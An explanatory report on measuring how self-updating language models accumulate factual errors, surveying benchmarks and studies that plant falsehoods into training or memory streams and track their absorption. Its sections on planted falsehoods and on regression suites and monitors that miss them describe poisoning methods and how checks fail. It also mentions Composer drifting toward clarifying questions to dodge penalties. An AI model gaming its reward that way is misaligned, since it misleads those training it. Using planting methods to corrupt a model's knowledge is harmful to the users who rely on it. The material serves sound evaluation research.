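# Measuring error accumulation in long-running self-updating models

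## How a model that keeps learning can accumulate errors

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which fragment of text is likely to come next. These calculations use numbers called weights, which are set during training. Developers have usually trained a model, stopped, tested it and released it without further changes. A self-updating model keeps learning from what it encounters or produces in use, which changes its later answers. Researchers mostly call this continual learning. It allows a system to pick up facts newer than its training. But the system can also pick up falsehoods, including its own, and errors can accumulate because each round of learning starts from the result of the last. Measuring error accumulation means running such a system for many rounds to find out how its factual accuracy changes, and why.

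### Three ways a system updates itself

The most direct way for a model to keep learning is to change its weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which shifts the weights so that the model's output becomes more like those examples. Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. Kongsilp (2026) built a research system of this type, described in *Learning through Discernment*. A small model worked through 30 simulated tasks a day, such as buying a product in a mock online shop, and each night a training run updated its adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

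Other systems leave the weights unchanged and write notes to a store outside the model, perhaps a folder of text files or a database. A search step later copies the relevant notes into the prompt, which is the text the model processes before it answers. The notes can therefore change the model's answers even though its weights stay the same. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes this from the way a chatbot adapts to earlier turns of one conversation, an effect that disappears when the session ends. Notes and weight changes both persist, and a single act of storing new content in either form is called a write.

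The slowest route is through the training data. A developer collects text that the model wrote or influenced (accepted answers, synthetic exercises, web pages that people drafted with its help) and trains the next version on it. Each version's weights are fixed at release, but later versions still learn from the output of earlier ones. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that SpaceXAI trained its model Grok 4.6 partly on an AI-generated dataset meant to improve reasoning, and also drew on the predecessor, Grok 4.5, in developing it. The two releases were a month apart, so even this route can be fairly quick.

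By late 2026, note stores were ordinary consumer technology. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of things users explicitly asked it to remember. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that compiles memories from past chats without being asked, and a newer version began reaching subscribers in June 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes that the model writes from users' corrections and preferences, and Anthropic says the agent loads them at the start of every conversation. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* described both products late in 2026 as already taking notes on their users. The move from dictated notes to automatic ones matters for accuracy because people know what a note contains when they dictate it.

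Models that update their weights during use are still mainly a research topic. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that developers normally freeze a frontier model's weights at deployment, so praising the model in a chat does not change them. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise class weight changes as "under research", while they describe memory as "already in wide use".

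There is at least one exception, Composer, a model that the coding-tool company Cursor retrains on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learns coding habits this way rather than facts about the world, so it is a better precedent for the updating process than for the decay of factual knowledge. *The plural of intelligence*, the home page of Noeri, a startup that raised $110 million in November 2026, also advertises business AIs that "keep learning from real work", but this is marketing copy, not evidence of results.

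### One false claim, followed round the loop

In a hypothetical case, the Velden Bridge opened in 1931, but a local-history page swaps two digits and gives the year as 1913. A system with a note store reads the page while helping a user plan a trip and saves a note that the bridge opened in 1913. Two weeks later, the user asks how old the bridge is. The search step finds the note, the model answers from it, and the user puts the answer in a travel article. In a later cycle (one round of input, writing and testing), the system reads that article and writes a second note. The store now holds two notes that agree, and unless someone recorded where each note came from, nothing in it shows that the second derives from the first.

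The other two routes also feed the model's output back into it. If the system trains each night on answers that users seemed happy with, a polite "thanks" makes the 1913 answer a training example, and the next day's model is more likely to repeat it. If the developer retrains on web text, the travel article ends up in the next version's training data.

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system's output can shape its later input in two ways. People react to the output, as the travel writer did, or the system picks its own next input, for instance by choosing what to search for. A system with the date 1913 in its notes might search for pages about bridges built before the First World War and miss the pages that would have corrected the date.

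Such loops predate language models. NELL, the never-ending language learner, spent years adding facts from the web to its own knowledge base. Kongsilp's experiments show how such a loop behaves under nightly training, using 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. When the model judged its own work, it improved and then got worse. When a separate judge misclassified polite reactions to failure as approval, the model collapsed in three of five lives after training on those failures on the first night. Across 97 two-week lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end worse (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a worse ending).

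These were mostly shopping tasks, with two very small models and simulated users, so I would not carry the numbers over to factual claims.

The same mechanism can operate outside shopping, though, because once a wrong lesson is in the training set, training makes the same mistake more likely. Many falsehoods will never complete this cycle, because a user corrects the answer or the search step never retrieves the note. Finding out how many do requires measurement.

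### Five kinds of wrong answer

Suppose a tester asks when the Velden Bridge opened and gets a wrong year. Several different histories could lie behind it.

An absorbed error is a specific false claim that the system makes because it learned it. For example, the system reads a page that gives the wrong year, 1913, stores that year, and later gives it as an answer. It tends to give the same wrong year however the tester words the question, and that year matches something in the input.

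A system forgets when it loses a correct answer because later writes disturbed it, without having learned a false claim about that fact. For example, a model that correctly gave an opening year as 1931 might, after a month of training on tax law, answer 1928, then 1940 on the next attempt, or give no answer. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) uses the term "negative interactions" for updates that disrupt existing behaviour in this way. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests for forgetting by training a model on 20 facts, one after another, and checking after each step whether the earlier ones are still usable. For comparison, it gives the original model the tested fact in its prompt. Note stores can also lose facts. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that condensing old notes can delete an exact date and leave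 a summary that still scores well on overall recall. Such a summary might say "opened between the wars", which is true but doesn't help someone who needs the year.

A stale answer was right when the system learned it but is wrong now because the world changed. For example, the system learned in March that the bridge's toll was two euros, and in September the operator raised it to three. The year the bridge opened cannot go stale, which makes it a convenient fact to test with. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to become outdated over time. Ding and colleagues note that even when the system has newer information, a summary from months ago can override it just by ranking higher in the search.

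A self-made error is a false claim that the system produced and then saved to its store or trained on. Suppose the local-history page correctly gives an opening in 1931 and a widening in 1954, but the model summarizes this as "opened in 1954" and saves the summary to the store. The error then looks the same as an absorbed one, and only a record of the original input can show that it didn't come from an outside source.

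Spread means new errors about facts that are related to an absorbed error but were never misstated in the stream, which is the ordered sequence of material the system learns from during the test. For example, a system that has absorbed the false date of 1913 for the Velden Bridge might answer that troops crossed it in the First World War, or that it is older than a neighbouring bridge from 1922, even though no document in the stream contained either claim.

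A single accuracy score does not distinguish between these kinds of change. If a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly before a run and 880 after it, it may have learned 20 falsehoods, or it may have forgotten 60 facts and learned 40 new ones. Even when the score stays the same, many answers may have changed from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right.

The difference matters because the repairs have little in common. Repairing an absorbed error means removing the false claim or outweighing it. If the claim is in a note store, this can be as simple as deleting the note. If it is in the weights, nobody knows how to do this reliably, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

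Deleting false notes does not bring back a forgotten fact, which the system has to learn again or rehearse alongside new material. Kongsilp's nightly training rehearsed only the 150 most recent training examples, so older lessons still faded. A filter against falsehoods would not stop a stale answer either, because the claim was true when it arrived. Dating the note and providing a newer source would help. Self-made errors arise even when the input is correct, so preventing them requires changing which of its own outputs the system accepts. Errors that spread are harder to fix because related errors may remain after the original is corrected. For example, a developer could restore the correct year, 1931, and the system could still repeat the false claim about the troops.

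### Log-probability

Counting right and wrong answers also misses slow change. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product soon becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum, called the log-probability, is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the model rates the text.

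Suppose the model initially gives "1931" a probability of 0.60 and "1913" a probability of 0.05, or about −0.5 and −3.0 in natural logarithms. Some cycles later the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35, or about −0.8 and −1.05. A model that always gives its most probable answer still answers 1931, so its accuracy score has not changed. But the belief margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the true year and the false one, has shrunk from about 2.5 to 0.25, and a few more copies of the travel article could reverse it. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model rates as probable or reliably asserts, and a high log-probability is not evidence that a claim is true.

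### Why a test before release lapses

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the standard life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing makes the evaluation useful because users get the same model that the evaluators tested. Without it, evaluators can ask about the Velden Bridge on Monday, get the correct date of 1931 and pass the system, but if the system is updated on the local-history page on Thursday, Monday's accurate result no longer describes the system in service.

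Many other evaluations and approvals also lapse when a model's weights change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that learning after release is limited mainly by "loss of certification" rather than computing time, because benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) makes a similar point about alignment techniques, many of which assume a single static model. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that developers also calibrate live monitors on the released version, so a monitor may raise alarms over inputs that the system has since learned to handle and miss new failures.

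Pacchiardi and colleagues seem right to count both weight updates and stored notes as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes note stores from its argument because the weights stay as tested. That distinction is somewhat relevant to safety training stored in the weights, but it matters very little for factual accuracy, because the user gets 1913 whether the error is in the notes or the weights.

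The obvious remedy is to test the model again after every update. Cursor does roughly that, running each new Composer version through a set of evaluations before release, which is feasible because its users share one model. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the same policy infeasible where updates are frequent and differ from user to user, since a million private note stores amount to a million different systems. Testing before release can also miss a gradual decline if it only compares each version with the one before, because losses too small to notice in a single comparison can compound over many updates.

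Fixed tests do not catch everything either. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's training at one point pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The team found this by monitoring the model in training and use, and changed the reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also warns that when tests are repeated, they can become part of what the system learns from, and a good score may then reflect practice at the test.

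A result from before release is still useful as a baseline if someone keeps measuring after release. Those later measurements should track how the number of false beliefs changes per cycle and which sources the changes come from.

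## Building the stream the model learns from

To count the errors a system picks up in each cycle, researchers need a record of every claim the system received and whether that claim was true at the time. Ordinary web pages and conversations don't come with this record, so researchers build their own stream. How they build it determines which errors the test can detect.

### Real changes and invented facts

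Wikidata is one source of realistic material. This public database stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Norway, capital, Oslo". Researchers can use its dated entries to list what changed over a period. Choi (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, built 24 monthly batches from January 2024 to December 2025, each with at most 200 changed facts, for a total of 4,739. Choi also kept a control group of unchanged facts that the models never trained on.

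Real-world changes soon lose their value as test material. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, report that an older benchmark of changes in political office was useful only from 2021 to 2023, because newer models' training data already contained the answers. A correct answer from one of these models may only reflect what it learned before the run.

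Altering real facts avoids that problem, but the altered facts contradict related facts the model has already learned. If a tester changes the United Kingdom's location from Europe to Oceania, a question about the next European football championship no longer has a sensible answer. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on altered versions of widely documented facts, and it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly.

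The ParallelEvents benchmark instead describes fictional elections, typhoons, tournaments and economic crises between 2030 and 2035, involving 24,530 people, places and other entities. Language models drafted the events, and human editors then revised about 35% of the entities so that, for example, a storm's severity matched its wind speed and no two disasters struck the same place at once.

A program can also invent the facts. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) builds on PhantomWiki, which generates fictional people linked by family and friendship and fills in template articles about them. Because the program stores all these links, it can always identify "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice". But template articles don't read much like the web. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) produced more natural documents about fictional events, and they report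 that making such data realistic is difficult.

Invented names need checking too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generated names that resemble real ones and removed any that matched an existing drug or disease. This could not guarantee that the models had never seen the remaining names, because nobody outside the developers can search all the training data. A simple precaution is to ask the starting model every question before the run and drop the facts it already gets right.

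The main weakness of invented facts is that they have few connections to what the model already knows. A model that learns a wrong opening year for a real bridge may also know about its engineer and the neighbouring town. That knowledge could help the model resist the error, or it could let the error spread to related facts. We would probably learn little about either effect from a purely fictional stream.

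A mixed stream is therefore the better choice, and *SynthWorlds* (2025) offers a way to compare its two halves. It contains parallel sets of documents and tasks, one with real names and one with invented names, and uses the gap in scores between them to measure how much prior knowledge helps. A tester could run matching streams in the same way to see whether errors build up faster where the model has no prior knowledge.

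### How WikiBigEdit turns database edits into questions

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, automated the collection of real facts. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs from eight consecutive periods between February and July 2024.

The software downloads the latest copy of Wikidata and compares it with the previous one to separate new or changed triples from unchanged ones. It then discards triples that would make poor questions, such as those with names in non-Roman script or phrases of more than five words. It also drops triples whose subject and relation have several possible objects, since a question about them would have more than one right answer.

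For each changed triple, the software next looks for a similar one whose answer the update should not change, so that a tester can check for side effects. The software also joins changed triples that have an item in common. If the podcast is named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, a tester can ask who makes the product that the podcast is named after. Only about 3.9% of the changed triples could be joined.

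Language models then turn the triples into questions and reword them, once plainly and once in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. A model that has learned the fact, rather than one wording of it, should answer every version. A final filter checks that each question mentions its subject and relation without giving away the answer.

This process can run again whenever a new copy of Wikidata appears, so the benchmark can keep growing. But only 10,409 of the pairs, about 2%, have a date, and many edits concern facts older than the period in which the edits appeared. One question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century, so the edit doesn't reflect a recent change in the world. These problems hardly matter for testing whether a model can take in new facts, but they are serious for measuring decay, because without dates a tester can't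 tell a stale answer from one that was never right.

### Dating every claim

If the Velden Bridge toll rises from two euros to three in September but the tester's answer key still lists two, a system that correctly updates will appear to be wrong.

*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) avoids this by attaching a timestamp to each triple. In its data, the world's richest person changes six times between January 2024 and September 2025, and Larry Ellison holds the title for a single day, so whether "Larry Ellison" is the right answer depends on the date in the question.

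Each claim needs an end date as well as a start date, because a value can end without a new one replacing it, as a toll does when the bridge closes. The tester should also record when the claim entered the stream, because documents often describe the past. An article that arrives in October can correctly report that the toll was two euros in June.

With these dates in a database, software can work out the right answer for any day. *Engram Injection* (2026) does this for 100 invented facts spread over 180 days. However, its note-based systems received dated records and the day of the question, while the systems that learned through their weights received no dates. Comparing the two therefore also measures the benefit of having dates.

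The database should also keep old answers. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores the answer from before each change so that a tester can recognize a stale answer. It uses administrative units that the reform left unchanged as controls.

Bad labels can look like damage to the model. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and trained a model on 500 changed facts at a time, then tested it on facts that had not changed. Under one training method, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which looked like severe forgetting. But many of the "changes" were reformatted names or reordered lists. When the researchers removed these, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the drop disappeared. Because they made all three fixes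 together, we can't tell how much of the drop the false updates caused, but the result is a good reason to check a sample of the stream by hand.

### Repetition and the OAKS results

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models on web pages collected after the models' original training data ended. Only 30–40% of the addresses were new, and the crawler had visited the rest before. Five of the six models got better at answering questions about older events. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models seeing old facts again in the revisited pages.

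A model can improve overall while getting worse on some questions. OLMo2-7B improved by 16.7 percentage points on true-or-false questions about older events, but it got 9.3% of them wrong after previously answering them correctly. A good test needs some facts that appear once and others that return, because a stream with no repeats would probably exaggerate forgetting compared with ordinary use, and one full of repeats would conceal it.

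Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the difference in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*. In their benchmark, OAKS (Online Adaptation to Continual Knowledge Streams), a model receives a long text in instalments of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after each one. The answer key gives the correct answer at every point, and that answer changes an average of 4.7 times per question.

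OAKS has two datasets. For one, OAKS-BABI, Kim and colleagues took 12 texts, each with 65 instalments, in which simple statements such as "Mary moves from kitchen to hallway" are scattered through passages from novels. A program tracked the people and objects and generated 1,224 questions with their changing answers. Some are about where a person is now, and others require counting or comparison, such as who has dropped more objects.

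OAKS-Novel uses 39 complete novels and 870 multiple-choice questions, such as what Elizabeth currently thinks of Mr Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions. Eighteen paid readers who already knew the books marked the right answer for every instalment and copied out the sentence that supported each change in the answer. They and the researchers kept or reworked only 55% of the drafts. The annotation cost $17,400.

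The 14 models averaged 39.4% on OAKS-BABI and 57.5% on OAKS-Novel. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on OAKS-BABI, at 66.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on OAKS-Novel, at 76.7%. Accuracy fell at later instalments, more steeply on OAKS-BABI. Kim and colleagues explain that the evidence there typically appears only once, so a model that misses it stays wrong, and its later answers become less accurate too. Novels often return to important facts, which gives the model another chance to catch them.

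That explanation is plausible, but OAKS only partly tests self-updating models. In the basic setup, the model rereads the accumulated text before each answer and stores nothing, so it cannot carry a mistake forward. Some of the decline may come from having more text to search. Kim and colleagues also tested three systems that maintain a memory, but all three used the same small model. OAKS is more useful as a pattern for dating answers than for measuring how stored errors build up.

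In the six model setups that Kim and colleagues examined closely, when the right answer had stayed the same since the previous instalment, the models changed their answer and got it wrong 32.1% of the time. So a tester who sees an answer change after a write can't assume that the write caused it.

### Keeping the difficulty level

A score can also fall because the questions get harder. In OAKS-BABI, a question about how many times Sandra has moved may require a longer count near the end of the text than at the beginning. Early instalments may also be easier because "unknown" is often the correct answer before any relevant evidence appears. Questions whose answers change more often are harder too, with average accuracy of 42.2% for two or three changes and 33.3% for six or more.

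In WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues check the difficulty of each period by reporting the share of its questions that existing models could not answer. This share stayed between 80% and 85% with no steady trend, but the size of the periods varied much more, from 26,790 to 121,754 question-answer pairs. A system that did worse in a large period might have struggled with the volume rather than with harder questions.

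The mix of subjects may matter too. Choi applied 200 edits with WISE, a method that keeps edited weights separate from the original ones. When the edits covered six kinds of relation, the model produced 45 different answers and scored 39% on multiple-choice questions. When they all concerned sports team membership, it produced 12 and scored 33%. WISE failed in both cases, since even the mixed edits did no better than the untouched model, but a stream that drifts towards one subject could cause a similar decline.

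Invented facts make these problems easier to control. The tester can write all of them before the run and check how hard the passages are to read by having the starting model answer each question with the source passage in its prompt. Assigning the facts to cycles at random then gives every cycle a similar mix of subjects and difficulty. Real changes have to arrive in date order, so the tester cannot shuffle them this way. Invented facts should therefore make up most of the stream.

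### Open and closed loops

In an open-loop test, the tester fixes the whole stream in advance. Several copies of the model can then receive the same input, so the tester can trace a difference between them to the one thing that was changed. An open-loop test can reveal some errors the model creates itself, but it cannot show what happens when the system's answers change what it reads next, as with the travel article about the Velden Bridge.

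A closed-loop test sends some of the system's output back as input. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes an example in a simulated email program. The model creates a label, renames it and then applies the renamed label to a message, so each step depends on the result of the previous one. Software checks the program's state directly rather than relying on the model's report.

In that experiment, a small model trained on a stronger model's successful attempts completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. This decline doesn't necessarily mean that errors were accumulating, because a model that completed every step with the same 74% reliability would finish about 41%, 22% and 5% of those chains. Steps were no easier on their own, as the model completed 60% of one-step chains. A tester therefore has to score each step, or each fact,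 separately before concluding that the system is getting worse.

Closed loops are harder to compare because each copy soon has a different stream. One solution is to keep the stream fixed except for some reserved places. In the open version, these places hold correct statements of earlier facts. In the closed version, they hold the system's latest answers about the same facts, right or wrong. If accuracy falls further in the closed version, feedback is the likely cause.

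### A specification for 60 cycles

The following design combines these choices. Its numbers are a reasonable starting point, not an established standard. Each cycle contains 200 claims, the same as Choi's monthly limit, each in its own short document.

| Type of claim | Per cycle | Share | Over 60 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | 50 | 25% | 3,000 |
| Legitimate updates | 10 | 5% | 600 |
| Repeats | 120 | 60% | 7,200 |
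| Filler | 20 | 10% | 1,200 |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 12,000 |

The share of repeats follows the web collections that Öncel and colleagues used, although a revisited page is only roughly equivalent to a repeated claim. The stream also includes filler, which consists of true claims that no question covers, because real streams mix several developing stories with unrelated material, as *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (2026) points out.

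Of the 50 new facts in each cycle, 40 are invented and 10 are real. Twenty of the 50 appear only once. The other 30 return in new wording 1, 3, 9 and 20 cycles after they first appear. Both groups have the same proportion of real facts. From cycle 21 onwards, this schedule fills all 120 places for repeats. Before then, facts the starting model has already learned fill the remaining places.

The stream updates only returning facts and real facts that the starting model knew. Facts that appear once don't change, so if the model later loses one, the loss is easier to recognize as forgetting. After a fact is updated, repeats of it give the new value.

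The test uses at least three copies of the model. The frozen copy receives no updates. The clean arm learns from the stream as described, and the planted arm learns from the same stream after the tester has replaced some of the filler with planted falsehoods. Both arms therefore receive the same true facts about everything the test covers.

After each cycle, the tester asks about every new fact introduced so far. With one wording per question, this comes to 91,500 answers per arm over the run. That is expensive but not unusual. OAKS-BABI needs about 78,000 answers per model, and Kim and colleagues ran each model only once because of the cost. A tester with less money could ask about only a random sample of the facts in most cycles.

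Testing only at the end would save effort but could mislead. Choi compared a method that retrained on all past facts every month with one that did so every six months and made small updates in between. The monthly method led by 4.9 percentage points in month 23 but trailed by 13.1 in month 24, just after the other method's full retraining. Because 60 is also a multiple of six, the last cycle of this test could likewise make a system with regular maintenance look better than it usually does.

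The log should have an entry for every claim in the stream, including those the system did not store. Each entry gives the claim's exact wording, type, truth value, start and end dates, and position in the stream. For each write, the log also includes the saved note or training example word for word, any earlier notes or answers the system used to produce it, and anything it replaced or deleted.

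The tester also saves a copy of the notes or weights after every cycle. With the log, the tester can trace an error the system introduced, such as the 1954 opening date, to the summary where it first appeared. Facts can't be read directly from weights, but the tester can find the cycle in which an answer changed by asking each saved copy the same question, then examine what the system trained on just before the change.

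## Planting falsehoods whose fate can be followed

When testers plant falsehoods, they write each false claim, decide when and how often it appears in the stream, and check beforehand that the starting model doesn't already assert it. They lack this information about errors that come from ordinary web pages. Suppose that after 40 cycles a system wrongly says that the Velden Bridge opened in 1913. If the error came from such pages, the testers cannot know when the system was first exposed to it, how many pages repeated it or how they worded it. The starting model may also have already had the year wrong.

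The tester can then calculate an absorption rate, which is the share of planted falsehoods that the system later asserts. A wrong guess can match a planted falsehood by chance, so the tester also needs the starting model's score on the same questions. In one set of runs in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026), the updated model asserted 6.4% of the falsehoods. The starting model had asserted the same share, so the figure does not show that the updated model had absorbed any.

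### Which claims to plant

Some planted falsehoods should contradict facts the starting model gives correctly, for example by naming Marseille as the capital of France. These test whether new material can displace a correct answer. Others should concern things the model has no information about, such as the profession of an invented person. Because there is no earlier answer to displace, these test how readily the system adopts claims it cannot check.

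The stream also needs true updates that, like the planted falsehoods, contradict what the model learned earlier. News that a country has a new president is one example. Without such updates, a system that rejected every claim that contradicted its existing knowledge would get a perfect score while that knowledge went out of date.

Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how similar falsehoods about known facts are to true updates. For each claim, they calculated how much less probability the original model assigned to it than to its own answer. In a random pair of one such falsehood and one true update, the falsehood had the larger gap only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also had phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, approve or reject claims. It accepted only 30% of the true updates, even when a trusted source confirmed them.

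Falsehoods also differ in plausibility. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sorted 24 false claims into four grades. The most plausible were about events after the model's training ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Next came false versions of earlier events, then technical claims that look right until examined, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law.

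Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 generated documents about each false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually kept to the claims when challenged, but was less consistent about the least plausible ones. For example, it used a planted inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A test with only absurd claims would therefore be a poor guide to how models handle plausible mistakes, such as two swapped digits.

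### The Metales and Grabenheinrich experiment

Metales and Grabenheinrich combined most of these elements in one stream. They used a program to generate 120 fictional people, each with a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport, for a total of 600 facts. Of these, 400 entered the stream as true. The program gave the other 200 wrong values to supply falsehoods about the fictional people. Falsehoods about known facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs real facts with altered versions. They used only facts for which the model already preferred the true version.

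The researchers varied the share of falsehoods up to 50%. With 400 true facts, a share *p* requires 400 × *p* / (1 − *p*) falsehoods, so they used 171 for a 30% share and 400 for a 50% share, half of each type. The true facts stayed the same at every share so that the learning scores were comparable. Some runs also had 100 true updates, which the researchers made by declaring the altered version of a known fact to be the new truth. Each claim appeared twice, in random order, and the system processed the stream in batches of 16.

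The main system under test trained an adapter only on claims whose surprise under the current model was above 1. Surprise is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the answer, so this cut-off corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. High surprise is a good sign that a claim is new, but a falsehood about a known fact is also improbable under the model, so it passes the filter too.

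For invented people, a falsehood counted as absorbed if the model ranked it above all 12 to 18 other possible values, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. For known facts, the test compared only the true answer with the false one, so the two scores are on different scales.

The surprise-driven system absorbed 99–100% of the falsehoods about known facts and 68–86% of those about invented people. The first figure doesn't depend much on the easier scoring. When the model could answer freely in one set of runs, it stated 98% of the known-fact falsehoods, up from none before.

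Surprise explained only a small part of why the system absorbed falsehoods. A control system that trained on the same number of randomly chosen claims from each batch absorbed 88.9% of the known-fact falsehoods, against 99.5% for the surprise-driven system. About a quarter of the training claims were false in both systems, matching the proportion in the stream (171 of 671).

In the study, training seems to have worked equally well whether or not a claim was true. In the same runs, the surprise-driven system learned 77% of the true facts about invented people and 79% of the falsehoods about them. It also learned 99% of the true updates and 99.5% of the known-fact falsehoods. Two models with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. This comparison between groups is rough because the study did not pair individual falsehoods with true claims.

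### Why a general knowledge test missed the falsehoods

Metales and Grabenheinrich had expected their main safeguard to be a regression suite, a fixed set of questions that a developer reruns after each update to check for damage. Theirs contained 200 known facts unrelated to the stream. After each batch, the software calculated how far the belief margin on these facts had shrunk since the start, and discarded the update if the margin had shrunk more than it normally did when the model learned from true claims.

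In this part of the study, a simulated judge with a fixed error rate first screened the claims. The results below are for a stream in which 30% of the claims were false.

| Judge's accuracy | Updates discarded per run | False share of learned claims, with and without the suite | New facts learned, with and without the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.0% and 22.2% | 46% and 60% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 14.7% and 15.3% | 40% and 67% |
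| 80% | 15.3 | 10.2% and 9.8% | 63% and 71% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% and 5.3% | 79% and 80% |

The suite slowed learning, because each discarded update contained true claims as well as false ones, but it did not filter out falsehoods. Metales and Grabenheinrich explain that a falsehood about one fact barely changes the model's answers about unrelated facts. A suite of questions closely related to each incoming claim might work better, but they did not try one.

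A much larger benchmark gave a similar result. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on false statements about a country's capital. Its score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions from many school and university subjects, fell by 4.39 percentage points. A copy trained on the true capital lost nearly as much, so most of the loss came from the extra training. The 0.31-point difference between the two could easily be chance.

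Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) report evidence on the other side in *In Praise of Stubbornness*. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, both several years old, on 2,000 facts and then on updates. Updates that contradicted nothing left the old facts mostly intact, but even 10 to 100 contradictory ones pushed accuracy on unrelated old facts below 60%.

Differences in set-up could explain this. In the GPT experiments, the model had only just learned the old facts, whereas Metales and Grabenheinrich tested facts from their model's original training and penalised drift in its answers about known facts. They still saw a mild version of the damage. Systems that learned most of the true updates kept 91–93% of untouched facts, compared with 97% for one that blocked most updates.

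A general suite is therefore worth running to check for forgetting, but a stable score is no evidence that the system has avoided learning falsehoods.

All of these results have limitations. The models in the main study had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and a run with 30% falsehoods and the added updates contained about 1,340 claims including repeats, far too few to show what happens over months. Every claim was a single short statement. The learning also depended partly on wording. When the researchers rephrased the questions, their systems gave the learned answer for only 39–41% of new facts and 3–37% of known-fact falsehoods.

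### Share, repetition and wording

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested a wider range of doses. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a false counterpart, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. They wrote both versions in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. Then they trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts were false.

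At 10%, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they did so 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and 100% more than 55% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the highest figure for the whole range from 50% up, but its detailed results contradict this. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

During a training run, the models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then flipped quickly, so a falsehood with no visible effect in one cycle may still take hold later. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, so a tester needs many facts at each dose.

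Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because they are shares of different things. In *Layer of Truth*, 50% means that the models trained only on texts about the tested facts, and half of those texts were false. Metales and Grabenheinrich counted distinct claims, and their stream never gave the correct version of a fact it misstated. Tian and Rizoiu used some false material that made up 1.76% of the training text. A useful report would give the false share of the whole stream and the number of false and true mentions of each fact.

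Systems that read documents instead of training on them may adopt a falsehood after very little exposure. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six set-ups of AI research agents, which search for documents and write up conclusions. None reached the planted false conclusion without misleading documents. On average, they reached it 54.7% of the time with one misleading document and between 58% and 61% of the time with two to five. A model with a note store also reads its notes instead of training on them, so a single false note may have about as much effect as several.

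In an earlier experiment, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested how long a planted falsehood lasts. For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, they created Outlandish, a dataset of five deliberately absurd paragraphs. One states that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago. They wrote 200 variations of each and inserted them while fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on unrelated tasks.

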